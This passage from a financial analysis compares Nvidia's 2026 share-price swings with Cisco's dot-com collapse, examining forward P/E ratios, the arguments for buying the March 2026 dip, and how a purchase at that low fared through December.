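| 2000 | 18.9 | 55% | 2.7 |
| 2001 | 22.3 | 18% | −1.0 |
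| 2002 | 18.9 | −15% | 1.9 |

Cisco's sales fell more suddenly than the yearly figures show. John Chambers, its chief executive, said sales had been growing by more than 60% until December 2000. In August 2001, Cisco (2001) reported that sales in the quarter to July were 25% lower than a year earlier and profit before unusual items was 86% lower.

Cisco had also prepared for sales that never came. Components were scarce during the boom, so it built up inventory and committed to buying more from suppliers. When demand dropped, it took a $2.25 billion charge for excess inventory, about 10% of that year's sales. By early 2026, Nvidia had made similar commitments on a much larger scale. A charge of 10% of its fiscal 2026 revenue would be about $22 billion. That would be painful, but Nvidia could afford it, having just earned $120.1 billion.

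By October 2002 Cisco was worth only about $60 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Its business recovered long before its share price did. Revenue reached $47.1 billion in fiscal 2014, two and a half times its fiscal 2000 level, according to Cisco's *Annual Report 2014* (2014). But the shares did not close above their 2000 peak of $80.06 until 10 December 2025, and by then consumer prices had risen almost 90%. Investors in 2000 were right that the internet would need far more of Cisco's equipment, but those who bought at the peak waited more than 25 years to get their money back, excluding dividends.

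### What looked similar in March 2026

The hyperscalers were spending heavily before they had the revenue to justify it. Todd Castagno of Morgan Stanley expected their capital spending to reach about 34% of sales in 2026 and 37% in 2028, compared with 32% in the dot-com era, according to Tatananni's *Has the AI Bubble Burst Already?*. A few very large companies dominated the S&P 500, which was trailing its equal-weight version by a margin similar to the one in 2001. Nvidia, like Cisco in 2000, was a profitable equipment seller that had become the most valuable company on the market.

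Investors had long paid more for a dollar of expected earnings from technology companies than from other companies. In a note of 27 March, which Roytburg reported, the research firm Capital Economics observed that this premium had almost disappeared, as it had in the final months of the dot-com bubble. The technology sector's forward P/E was 20 that day, against 19.3 for the whole S&P 500. Since technology makes up about a third of the index, the other companies must have traded at about 19 times expected earnings, a premium of about 5% for technology.

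Capital Economics itself doubted that the parallel meant much, because analysts' earnings forecasts for technology companies had held up while share prices fell. It did not expect the war to derail AI construction and expected valuations to recover later in the year. But it warned that a long war could push the S&P 500 down to 6,000, about 5% below its close on 30 March.

John Higgins, the firm's chief markets economist, had written two days earlier that the AI bubble had already burst, if a bubble just means a high relative valuation. Rogelberg's *One AI bubble has already burst* (2026) reports that Higgins' measure peaked at nearly 75% in late 2024, compared with more than 150% in the early 2000s. The article calls these figures price-earnings ratios, but percentages make more sense as the technology sector's premium over other shares. If so, the AI premium peaked at about half the earlier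 one.

In February the firm had argued that American shares were in the late stages of a bubble, according to Fortune (2026). It also expected the technology-led rally to resume in 2026, as it explained in *Why we still believe in the AI rally, and the S&P 500* (2026). The two views are compatible, because prices can rise a long way in the late stages of a bubble. The firm's reassurance in March was therefore more a judgement about timing than a denial of the danger.

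### How far valuations fell, and why

Nvidia's forward P/E fell to just over 19, its lowest since 2019, according to Krauskopf. Cisco's peak multiple was far higher, as were those of other Nasdaq-100 companies at the time. *Cisco and the Kids (corrected)* (Hirschey, 2001) put the average P/E of the Nasdaq-100 at its 2000 peak at six to eight times the highest ever reached by the "Nifty Fifty", the fashionable growth shares of the early 1970s. If that highest figure was the group's 1972 average of 37.3, the Nasdaq-100's average was roughly 220 to 300. In late March 2026 the index traded at 21 times expected earnings, according to Advisor Perspectives. Companies with tiny profits inflate averages like the one for 2000, but the gap is still enormous.

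A lower price and higher expected earnings both reduced Nvidia's forward P/E. In the table, the October multiple comes from The Edge Singapore, the March one from Krauskopf, and the other two from van Doorn's *These 20 stocks in the now-cheap tech sector* (2026). The last column is the price divided by the multiple.

| Date | Price | Forward P/E | Expected earnings per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | $207.04 | just under 34 | about $6.10 |
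| 31 December | $186.50 | 24.5 | $7.61 |
| 27 March 2026 | $167.52 | just over 19 | about $8.70 |
| 13 April | about $189 | 20.8 | about $9.10 |

Between October and 27 March the price fell 19.1% and expected earnings rose about 43%:

(1 − 0.191) / (1 + 0.43) = 0.57

The multiple therefore fell by about 43%. The lower share price accounts for about 37% of that fall and higher expected earnings for 63%, using the same logarithmic method applied earlier to the fall in the share price. This split is approximate because the October and March multiples come from different data providers.

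Some of the rise in expected earnings came from the 12-month window moving forward by five months, because a growing company earns more in later months. If analysts expected Nvidia's earnings to grow by 40% a year, this shift alone would raise expected earnings by about 15%, even if no analyst became more optimistic.

Microsoft's ratio of share price to expected earnings, by contrast, fell mostly because its shares lost 20.5%, while expected earnings rose only 6.1%. The ratio went from 27.4 at the end of December to 20.6 in mid-April. Across the technology sector, share prices fell 9.8% between the end of December and late March, while analysts raised their forecast of first-quarter earnings by 8.0% (Butters, 2026, *Earnings Insight*).

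Technology shares thus did not lose their premium in the way Capital Economics' parallel suggests. Multiples fell in the dot-com crash because share prices collapsed. In 2026 prices fell much less, and strong earnings accounted for more of the fall in multiples, as Goldman Sachs strategists led by Peter Oppenheimer pointed out in August, according to Investing.com's *Goldman* (2026).

### A low multiple of inflated earnings

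A share with a forward P/E of 19 can still be in a bubble, because the ratio uses forecast earnings. If hyperscalers were buying too many chips, Nvidia's sales and the profits analysts expected from them were too high to last. Higgins thought there might be a bubble in chipmakers' earnings even if there was none in their price-to-earnings ratios. He called this kind of bubble rare and saw no sign yet of earnings falling. Oppenheimer's team reached a similar view of the technology sector in August.

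Accounting rules make a building boom look especially profitable. Suppose Microsoft pays Nvidia $60 billion for chips and depreciates them over six years. At a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia reports $45 billion of gross profit at once, while Microsoft deducts only $10 billion a year. The two companies' combined profits rise by $35 billion in the first year, before tax and any revenue from the chips. If Microsoft buys no chips the next year, Nvidia makes no gross profit from it, but Microsoft still deducts $10 billion for the first purchase.

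Much of the technology sector's profit growth came from companies on Nvidia's side of such deals. Butters expected the sector's first-quarter earnings to rise 45.1% from a year earlier, but only 20.3% without semiconductor companies.

Cisco's history shows how wrong forecasts can be at such a time. In early 2000, analysts expected its sales to grow by more than 35% a year for two years, which would have taken them from $18.9 billion in fiscal 2000 to about $34.5 billion in fiscal 2002. Actual sales in fiscal 2002 were back at $18.9 billion. An investor who thought Cisco was reasonably priced on its expected sales was relying on a figure nearly twice the actual one.

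Memory makers were an extreme example. Micron's shares closed at $422.90 on 20 March 2026, only 4.5 times the $92.35 a share that analysts expected it to earn in fiscal 2027, according to *S&P 500 Earnings Update* (2026). But that price was 53 times the $8.02 a share it had earned in fiscal 2025. Analysts already expected earnings to slip to $79.54 a share in fiscal 2028, and the low multiple suggests that investors feared a much bigger drop.

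The cyclically adjusted P/E, or CAPE, divides the price by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years, so a short boom in profits affects it less than it affects the forward P/E. Capital Economics calculated that the S&P 500's CAPE had risen above 40 by June 2026, a level last seen before the dot-com bubble burst, according to *Stretched S&P 500 valuations may point to late-stage AI boom, strategist says* (2026). Investors disagreed about whether the jump in profits would last. The CAPE makes shares look too expensive if the jump is permanent, and the forward P/E makes them look too cheap if it is temporary.

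### If Nvidia's earnings fell by half

Nvidia's forward P/E was 19, based on a share price of $165.17 and expected earnings of about $8.70 a share. If analysts then learned that it would earn only $4.35, the multiple at the same price would double to 38, and the shares would look expensive instead of cheap. The price would then depend on the multiple investors were willing to pay for the lower earnings.

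| Forward P/E on $4.35 | Share price | Change from $165.17 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $131 | −21% |
| 19 | $83 | −50% |
| 15 | $65 | −60% |

Investors might pay 30 times earnings if they expected a quick recovery, or 15 if they thought the boom was over.

Of every $100 of Nvidia's expected revenue in early 2026, about $25 would go on making the products and about $10 on research and other operating costs, leaving $65 before tax. If operating costs stayed the same and the gross margin remained 75%, revenue would have to fall by 43% to halve that profit. If weaker demand also forced Nvidia to lower prices, reducing the gross margin to 65%, a 35% fall in revenue would be enough.

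Hyperscalers accounted for about 46% of Nvidia's revenue. If they halved their purchases and other customers bought as much as before, revenue would fall by about 23% and profit by about 27%. For profit to halve, other customers would also have to buy much less, or prices would have to fall sharply.

Nvidia's lower operating costs relative to sales make its profits less fragile than Cisco's were. In the quarter to July 2000, operating costs took up about 38% of Cisco's sales, nearly four times Nvidia's proportion. When Cisco's sales fell by a quarter, those costs hardly moved and used up almost all the remaining gross profit.

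Nvidia's margins are also a risk, because its low P/E depends on them. In December 2025 it traded at about 24 times sales, against 31 for Cisco at its peak, according to Slashdot's *Cisco Stock Hits New All-Time High* (2025). The gap between their P/Es was far larger. Nvidia kept 56 cents of each dollar of fiscal 2026 revenue as net income, while Cisco kept 14 cents in fiscal 2000. With Cisco's margin, Nvidia's P/E on past earnings at the March low would have been about 130 instead of 33.7. Competition from AMD and from customers' own chips could lower Nvidia's margins, though nobody was forecasting a fall that large.

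### How much a lower starting valuation helps

The investment firm GMO (2026) warned in January that at past market peaks investors had paid record multiples of record earnings, 21 times earnings in October 1929 and 35 times in March 2000. It expected the AI bubble to end with a plunge in profits and a severe decline in valuations. By late March valuations had fallen considerably, but profits were still rising.

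Cisco's market value fell mostly because investors paid a lower multiple of its earnings. Between fiscal 2000 and fiscal 2002, its net income fell by about 29%, and its market value would have fallen by the same percentage if the multiple had not changed. Instead, the multiple fell from over 200 to about 32, and market value fell by about 89%. Nvidia's shares could suffer a comparable loss from a falling multiple alone only if investors valued them at about two times expected earnings.

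The comparison is less reassuring on past earnings. Nvidia traded at 33.7 times earnings at its March low, close to Cisco's multiple of about 32 at the bottom of the crash in October 2002. But Cisco's multiple was based on fiscal 2002 profits, which had already fallen, while Nvidia's was based on the highest profits in its history.

### Customers who can pay their bills

Many of the telecom companies that had borrowed to build networks ran out of money and stopped ordering equipment. Nearly new equipment from some of the failed companies then went on sale cheaply, competing with new products. The hyperscalers were in a much better position in March 2026 because they paid for most of their capex with cash from older businesses. Jonas Goltermann of Capital Economics cited these profitable core businesses as a reason not to expect a crash in 2026, according to ShareCafe. Mark Malek of the broker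 Muriel Siebert went further, saying today's technology leaders generated free cash flow that "simply did not exist in any prior era".

This is a good reply to the fear that Nvidia's largest customers might go bankrupt, and it means that if they cut their orders, they would still be in business to buy chips later. But the point about free cash flow was getting weaker, and by August Oppenheimer's team said technology companies were turning to debt and equity markets for funding.

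Even a profitable company can cancel an order if it no longer expects a good return, and its shareholders may reward it for doing so. Some of Nvidia's other customers, such as the neoclouds and the companies supplying OpenAI, depended on outside money much as the telecom companies had.

A better argument against the parallel is that telecom companies had laid more fibre than anyone could use, while in March 2026 hyperscalers could not build data centres fast enough to serve their customers. This argument needs some caution, because a shortage can make demand look stronger than it is by leading customers to order early and order more than they need. Cisco had been short of components only months before it wrote off inventory.

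Nvidia's quarterly revenue kept rising in the months after the March low, which rules out a quick collapse in orders but not a later one. Cisco's sales were still growing by more than 60% nine months after its shares had peaked.

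## The case for buying the fall, and how it turned out

On 30 March 2026, as Nvidia's shares fell to their low, many Wall Street strategists were telling clients to buy technology shares in the hope of a rebound, a strategy known as buying the dip. The advice looked excellent for about six months, but anyone who bought Nvidia that day and still held it in early December had lost money.

### Technology shares looked cheap next to the rest

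The most common argument was valuation, which a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives set out on the day of the low. The Nasdaq-100 traded at 21 times expected earnings, only 1.7 points above the S&P 500's multiple. The gap had been that narrow just a quarter of the time since the dot-com crash. After a similar narrowing in September 2013, the Nasdaq-100 had its best quarter relative to the S&P 500 in six quarters. Bloomberg also noted that the Nasdaq-100 beat the S&P 500 by a wide margin after the most recent narrow gap.

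Julian Emanuel of the investment firm Evercore ISI called the chart of the two indexes' valuations compelling and said some technology shares were cheaper, relative to earnings, than at the bottom of the pandemic crash. Ohsung Kwon of Wells Fargo expected the Nasdaq-100 to start outperforming almost immediately.

The gap was narrow for a quarter of the time since the crash, or nearly six years, so two good spells within that period are weak evidence of what usually came next.

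Overlapping periods can make such a sample look much bigger than it is. Suppose the gap stays narrow for 60 trading days, and an analyst measures the return over the quarter (63 trading days) following each one. Neighbouring results share 62 of their 63 days, and all 60 together cover only 122 trading days, which is less than two separate quarters. A single rally can therefore be counted as 60 successes.

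The argument was also about relative returns. If the S&P 500 falls 20% and the Nasdaq-100 falls 15%, the Nasdaq-100 has outperformed, but its buyers have still lost money. A valuation gap measured in points is also hard to compare across decades, because a difference of 1.7 points is a 9% premium when the S&P 500 trades at 19.3 times earnings and a 12% premium at 14 times.

### Expected profits were still rising

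Analysts expected the technology sector's profits to grow more than twice as fast as the S&P 500's in 2026. Tom Lee, head of research at the investment research firm Fundstrat, thought it made no sense for technology shares to lose their whole premium while the companies' earnings grew steadily. In Fundstrat's *Nasdaq Composite Enters Correction Territory Due to 'Fog of War'*, he recommended the Magnificent Seven, which he thought had beaten the market since the war began. Nvidia had, but Microsoft and Meta had fallen further than the S&P 500.

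Lee's argument relied on forecasts rather than past patterns, so it avoided the problem of a small sample, but the forecasts could be wrong. Kevin Gordon of the broker Charles Schwab thought technology shares had a good chance of a rally, but warned that "optimistic earnings estimates" might not yet reflect the disruption from a long war. If the war dragged on, he expected investors to prefer traditional defensive shares, which are shares in companies whose sales hold up in bad times.

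Others wanted to buy only some technology shares. Michael O'Rourke of the broker JonesTrading advised investors to pick the companies they were most confident in. Christopher Harvey of CIBC Capital Markets named Alphabet, Apple, Nvidia and Palantir, a data-analysis company.

### Investors already held few technology shares

Deutsche Bank put investors' positions in technology in the 28th percentile, meaning they had been lower in only 28% of past readings. Light positions can help prices recover because investors who have already sold cannot sell again and may need to buy if the shares start rising.

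But a reading in the 28th percentile is not extreme. More than a quarter of readings are at least that low, and investors could still sell more. Positions also tend to shrink when prices fall, so the low reading partly reflects the fall in technology shares.

Options traders seemed gloomier about Nvidia itself. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, and a call gives the right to buy. Schaeffer's, a research firm that specialises in options, reported in *Signal* (2026) that over ten days traders had bought or sold 72 Nvidia puts for every 100 calls, a higher ratio than on 98% of days in the past year. The firm thought the shares could rise if this pessimism faded. But calls still outnumbered puts, and some of the puts probably belonged to shareholders insuring shares they meant to keep.

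### A chart signal with five earlier cases

Schaeffer's also made the most precise forecast. Its analyst Rocky White looked at Nvidia's 260-day moving average, the average price over about a year of trading. The signal required two things:

- The shares had spent at least 80% of the past two weeks, and of the past 42 sessions, above the average.
- They had then come within three-quarters of a typical day's price range of it.

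This had happened five other times in ten years. The shares were higher a month later in four of those cases, with an average gain of 14.7%. The same gain from that afternoon's price of $166.84 would take Nvidia to $191.

The shares had risen four times out of five. If they were equally likely to rise or fall in any month, 19% of samples of five would include at least four rises. If they rose in 60% of all months, 34% would. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 28% to 99%, so the five cases give only a very rough estimate.

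The average gain of 14.7% is also weak evidence, because one large return could account for most of it. Returns of −5%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 58.5%, for example, have the same average. A useful signal also has to beat the return from simply holding Nvidia, not just zero, because the stock had risen enormously over those ten years. Even someone who bought at the 2018 high of $7.25 had gained about 3.5% a month by 30 March 2026.

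The rule also has many adjustable parts: 260 days, 42 sessions, 80%, three-quarters of a day's range. An analyst who tried 20 unrelated rules with no predictive value would have a 98% chance of finding at least one with four or more successes out of five. Variations on a single rule are related, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 19%.

### Those who expected another fall

One of the sceptics was Lee's colleague Mark Newton, who studies price charts at Fundstrat. He said on the last weekend of March that there was probably "one more shoe to drop". He saw plenty of pessimists, but he thought a better sign of a low would be optimists giving up and selling, which they had not yet done. If the market fell again within a few weeks, he would be inclined to "hold your nose and buy".

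On 27 March Newton expected Nvidia's shares to weaken to about $165 before stabilising, and they closed at $165.17 in the next session. His advice to wait was less useful than this forecast. The S&P 500 fell only 0.4% on 30 March and rose 2.9% the next day, so anyone waiting for a dramatic final drop missed the start of the rally.

Steve Sosnick observed that investors had become less willing to buy on slightly good news. This was another reason for doubt, because it suggested that buyers might not support prices as they had in earlier falls.

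### The recovery of April and May

Nvidia closed at $208.26 on 24 April, 26% above its low and just above its October record close. investingLive counted 13 rises in about 18 trading days. On 14 May the shares closed at $235.74, 43% above their low six and a half weeks earlier.

Hopes of peace started the recovery, lifting Nvidia by 5.6% on 31 March, and a ceasefire took hold in April. By 24 April the shares had risen $43.09 from their low. But returning to their prewar price of $177.19 required only $12.02 of that gain, or 28%.

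Most of the rest came during a rally in chipmakers. GMT8 Press reported that the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index rose for 18 sessions in a row, its longest winning streak. It attributed Nvidia's rise to expectations of continued AI spending and to lower valuations, which had drawn investors back to large technology companies. Strong earnings across the market also helped. During trading on 24 April, Intel was up 24% and AMD 14%, while Nvidia was up less than 5%.

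At first, Nvidia's shares rose mostly because investors paid more for each dollar of expected earnings. Between 27 March and 13 April the share price rose 13%, while expected earnings rose only about 5%, so the higher multiple accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gain.

The other large technology companies also recovered between 31 March and 24 April. Amazon rose about 25%, Nvidia 20%, Alphabet 18%, Meta 17%, Microsoft 13%, Apple 7% and Tesla 1%, as calculated from First Trust's first-quarter returns and investingLive's year-to-date figures. An investor who followed Lee's advice to buy the whole group, putting equal amounts in each company, would have earned about 14%, not counting the jump on 31 March.

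Higher capital spending plans gave Nvidia's investors another reason for optimism. In February the four hyperscalers' plans totaled at most $665 billion. By June the maximum was $720 billion, according to the Associated Press. If Nvidia received a quarter of the extra $55 billion, its revenue would rise by about $14 billion, or 6% of its fiscal 2026 total. That is small compared with a 43% rise in the shares, so investors must also have become more confident about later years or more willing to take risks.

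Nvidia's shares fell back during their recovery, from a close of $216.61 in the last week of April to $199.57 at the end of the month, according to Convex Trade's figures. A buyer who waited for the new record on 24 April as proof of recovery was losing money within a week.

### The selloffs from June to September

The doubts about AI spending returned in June. Alphabet said it would sell $80 billion of new shares. It also raised its capex plan for 2026 to as much as $190 billion and expected spending to "significantly increase" in 2027. If Alphabet's operations brought in the same cash as in 2025, capex of $190 billion would exceed that cash by only about $25 billion. The much larger share sale therefore suggests that Alphabet was preparing for several years of heavy spending. Selling shares avoids interest payments but leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

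On 22 June Amazon and Alphabet fell about 5%, and the next day the selling spread to chipmakers. Micron and SanDisk dropped more than 10% during trading and Nvidia 3%, according to ABC News' *Tech stocks are plummeting. Is AI to blame?* (2026). Some analysts blamed profit-taking, which was plausible for SanDisk, up 735% for the year, but less so for Nvidia, up 8%. Others cited interest rates, since futures prices implied about a 50% chance that the Fed would raise rates in September. Sosnick called the fall "a downdraft, not a crash", but thought it fair to ask whether the return on AI spending was sustainable.

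In July the chip index fell 10% in one week, leaving it 21% below its June peak. Advisor Perspectives' *Momentum Trade Moves into Bear Market Territory* attributed the fall mainly to investors leaving crowded positions, rather than to any single event. Positioning had been an argument for buying in March, but by July it was an argument against, at least for chip shares. At the end of that week the Chinese company Moonshot released a new model, Kimi K3, and claimed that it outperformed the newest version of Anthropic's Claude. This revived the fear that cheaper competitors would stop American companies from earning a good return on their data centres. Energy shares also rose on news that the United States would reinstate its blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, so the war still mattered to investors.

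The selloff of 14 September had a different cause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for stronger safety measures and slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and others had backed him. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Nvidia fell more than 3% that morning, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose between 1% and 2%. Gil Luria of the investment bank D.A. Davidson said that if progress slowed, hyperscalers could stop building and collect the returns on what they already owned. Their free cash flow would rise because they would buy fewer of Nvidia's chips.

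This complicates the March advice to buy "Big Tech" as a group. In March investors had sold shares in both Nvidia and its customers, partly because they feared the customers' spending would not pay off. A cut in that spending would hurt Nvidia but could help Microsoft or Meta. Technology analyst Dan Ives doubted that a slowdown would reduce demand, since other companies and China could use the time to catch up. Luria also doubted that the AI companies were really slowing down.

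### The record of October and the autumn fall

Each of these falls was temporary. *NVIDIA (NASDAQ:NVDA) Stock Jumps 2.1%* (Bannon, 2026) reports that Nvidia closed at $233.95 on 2 October. The Nasdaq Composite reached new highs on 5 October, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Hits New Highs on AI Boom Optimism*. The next day Nvidia reached its intraday record of $243.37, which valued it at $5.86 trillion.

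Nvidia had given investors good reasons to buy. It forecast sales growth of 70% for fiscal 2028, compared with the 45% investors had expected, and authorised another $150 billion of share repurchases, the largest programme ever. Yet its forward P/E was only about 17, according to 金融界's *英伟达再创历史新高，冲击全球首家6万亿美元市值纪录* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. That was lower than at the March low, even though the share price was now at a record high.

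The rally ended within weeks. On 29 October Alphabet lost more than $500 billion of market value, and the next day the Nasdaq Composite fell more than 3.5% and Intel as much as 30%. Investors were punishing any disappointment in third-quarter results because they wanted "payback" after several good years, according to Kathleen Brookes of the trading firm XTB. By then the four hyperscalers and Oracle had committed $800.6 billion to AI in 2026. This total includes Oracle, so it is not directly comparable with June's $720 billion. Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026) rounded it up to nearly $1 trillion.

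Nvidia fell 9.3% on 5 November, taking its loss of market value since its October record to nearly $1.4 trillion (Puri, 2026). That is a fall of about 24%, which put the shares in a bear market.

Huang's departure deepened the fall. On 19 November Nvidia closed at $145.98, two days after reporting quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than twice that of a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Ends at $145.98 as Shares Hit a Fresh 52-Week Low* (2026). The shares fell again the next day, leaving the company worth roughly $3 trillion, and the Nasdaq-100 briefly traded 20% below its October record.

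On Monday 23 November Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, and the shares rose more than 31% during trading. That took the company's value back to about $4 trillion (Hong, 2026, *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*), which was also its value at the March low. James St. Aubin of Ocean Park Asset Management warned in *Jensen Huang's stunning Nvidia return sparks relief for battered AI trade* (AsiaOne, 2026) that Huang's return "doesn't answer the big questions", which included how companies would finance AI spending and whether it would earn enough. Investors also expected the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections to bring more political resistance to data centres.

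St. Aubin's warning proved right within days. By 28 November the shares were down 26% for the month, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026). They fell another 7.8% on 4 December, when Nvidia announced that it would miss its quarterly reporting deadline for the first time since 2006. It cited the board's investigation and a material weakness in its internal controls, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026).

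The late report cannot explain the whole fall, because Broadcom and AMD fell by about as much during the session. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets for the quarter. Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) linked the selling to doubt that AI could earn enough to justify the investment, which was also the main worry in March.

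Interest rates had become a bigger problem than in March. Investors expected the Fed to raise rates the following week. The ten-year yield was 5.01%, even after that day's weak employment figures had lowered it slightly, compared with a peak of 4.43% on 26 March. Brent crude cost $91.63 a barrel, less than in late March.

### What a purchase at the March low earned

The table shows how much a buyer at the 30 March close had gained or lost by later dates, before dividends. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Narrow Loss to 4.12% in 11:08 a.m. ET Snapshot* (2026) gives a price and percentage change for 12 November that imply the 11 November close. The July price comes from *英伟达股价下跌3.3% 总市值跌破5万亿美元* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻.

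| Date | Nvidia's price | Change since 30 March |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | $174.40 | +5.6% |
| 24 April | $208.26 | +26.1% |
| 30 April | $199.57 | +20.8% |
| 14 May | $235.74 | +42.7% |
| 27 July, during trading | $198.68 | +20.3% |
| 2 October | $233.95 | +41.6% |
| 6 October, intraday record | $243.37 | +47.3% |
| 11 November | about $173.70 | +5.2% |
| 19 November | $145.98 | −11.6% |
| 3 December | about $150.60 | −8.8% |
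| 4 December | about $138.80 | −16.0% |

The last two prices are also calculations. Ivanov (2026), in *Nasdaq 100 falls 2.2% as Nvidia drops 7.6% on AI profit doubts*, put the shares at $139.08 on the afternoon of 4 December, down 7.63%, which implies a close of about $150.60 the day before. A Thai news report, RYT9's *หุ้น Nvidia ร่วง 7.8% หลังมีข่าวอาจยื่นรายงานผลประกอบการรายไตรมาสล่าช้า* (2026), gives the fall at the close as 7.8%.

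The S&P 500 closed at 7,297.07 on 4 December, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). That was 15% above its closing low of 30 March. Someone who bought only Nvidia that day, rather than a fund tracking the index, had lost about 15% by December.

Huang's troubles do not account for all of Nvidia's loss. The shares fell 28.6% between the intraday record of 6 October and the close of 11 November, the day before he resigned, and a further 20% by 4 December. Measured in logarithms, about 60% of the fall came before the resignation. The revelations about him may have caused some of that earlier fall, but doubt about AI spending had been pushing the shares down since late October.

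### Which arguments held up

Lee and the others who relied on earnings were right about earnings. At the October record, a forward P/E of 17 implied expected earnings of about $14.30 a share, 64% more than in late March. Part of that increase came from the forecast window moving forward six months, which alone would add about 18% if earnings were growing at 40% a year. The share price had risen 47% from its low, so higher expected earnings accounted for all of the gain and offset a lower multiple.

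But the share price fell even as earnings rose. If analysts still expected $14.30 a share on 4 December, Nvidia's forward P/E had fallen below 10. An investor who bought in March because 19 times earnings looked cheap would have been right about the company's profits and still lost money, because by December other investors were paying only about half as much for each dollar of expected earnings.

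The valuation argument was borne out at first, as technology shares rose more than those of any other sector between the Fed's March and April meetings, as the strategists had predicted. But they had not said how long the advantage would last, so it is hard to say what result would have proved them wrong. Supporters and critics can each choose a date that suits them, because the return on Nvidia is a 43% gain or a 16% loss depending on the date used.

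Fund managers reduced their cash between March and August as prices rose, which fits the positioning argument. This is weak support, because managers generally hold less cash after a rally, whatever started it.

Schaeffer's forecast is the easiest to judge because it named a period and a price. Nvidia passed $191 by 15 April, and on 30 April it was 19.6% above the price in the article, compared with the average of 14.7%. The article also recommended selling options, because Nvidia's shares had usually moved less than options prices implied. Anyone who sold calls on that advice would have given up much of the rise if they owned the shares, and could have lost heavily if they didn't.

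### Why one success proves little

The signal's record improved from four successes out of five to five out of six. The 95% confidence interval is still very wide, from 36% to almost 100%.

Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that the rule works, in which case the shares rise 90% of the time after it. Otherwise the rule is worthless, and they rise 60% of the time, as they might after any date. After one more success, the chance that the rule works becomes:

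0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 14%

The investor should be slightly more confident than before, but nowhere near convinced.

The valuation, positioning and chart arguments for buying were partly based on the same fall in prices. When technology shares fall, their P/E ratios drop, investors' positions shrink and prices move closer to their long-term averages. The success of all three arguments therefore did not confirm each one separately. The whole market also rallied afterwards, with the S&P 500 up 15% in the second quarter, so almost any reason for buying shares on 30 March would have looked good by June.

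On 5 November Nvidia was again more than 20% below its record, at about $185 a share, an estimate based on the market value it had lost. Its forward P/E was about 13, much lower than in March, and analysts expected faster growth. An investor who bought then for the same reasons had lost about 25% by 4 December, while one who bought at the March low had gained 21% after a month.
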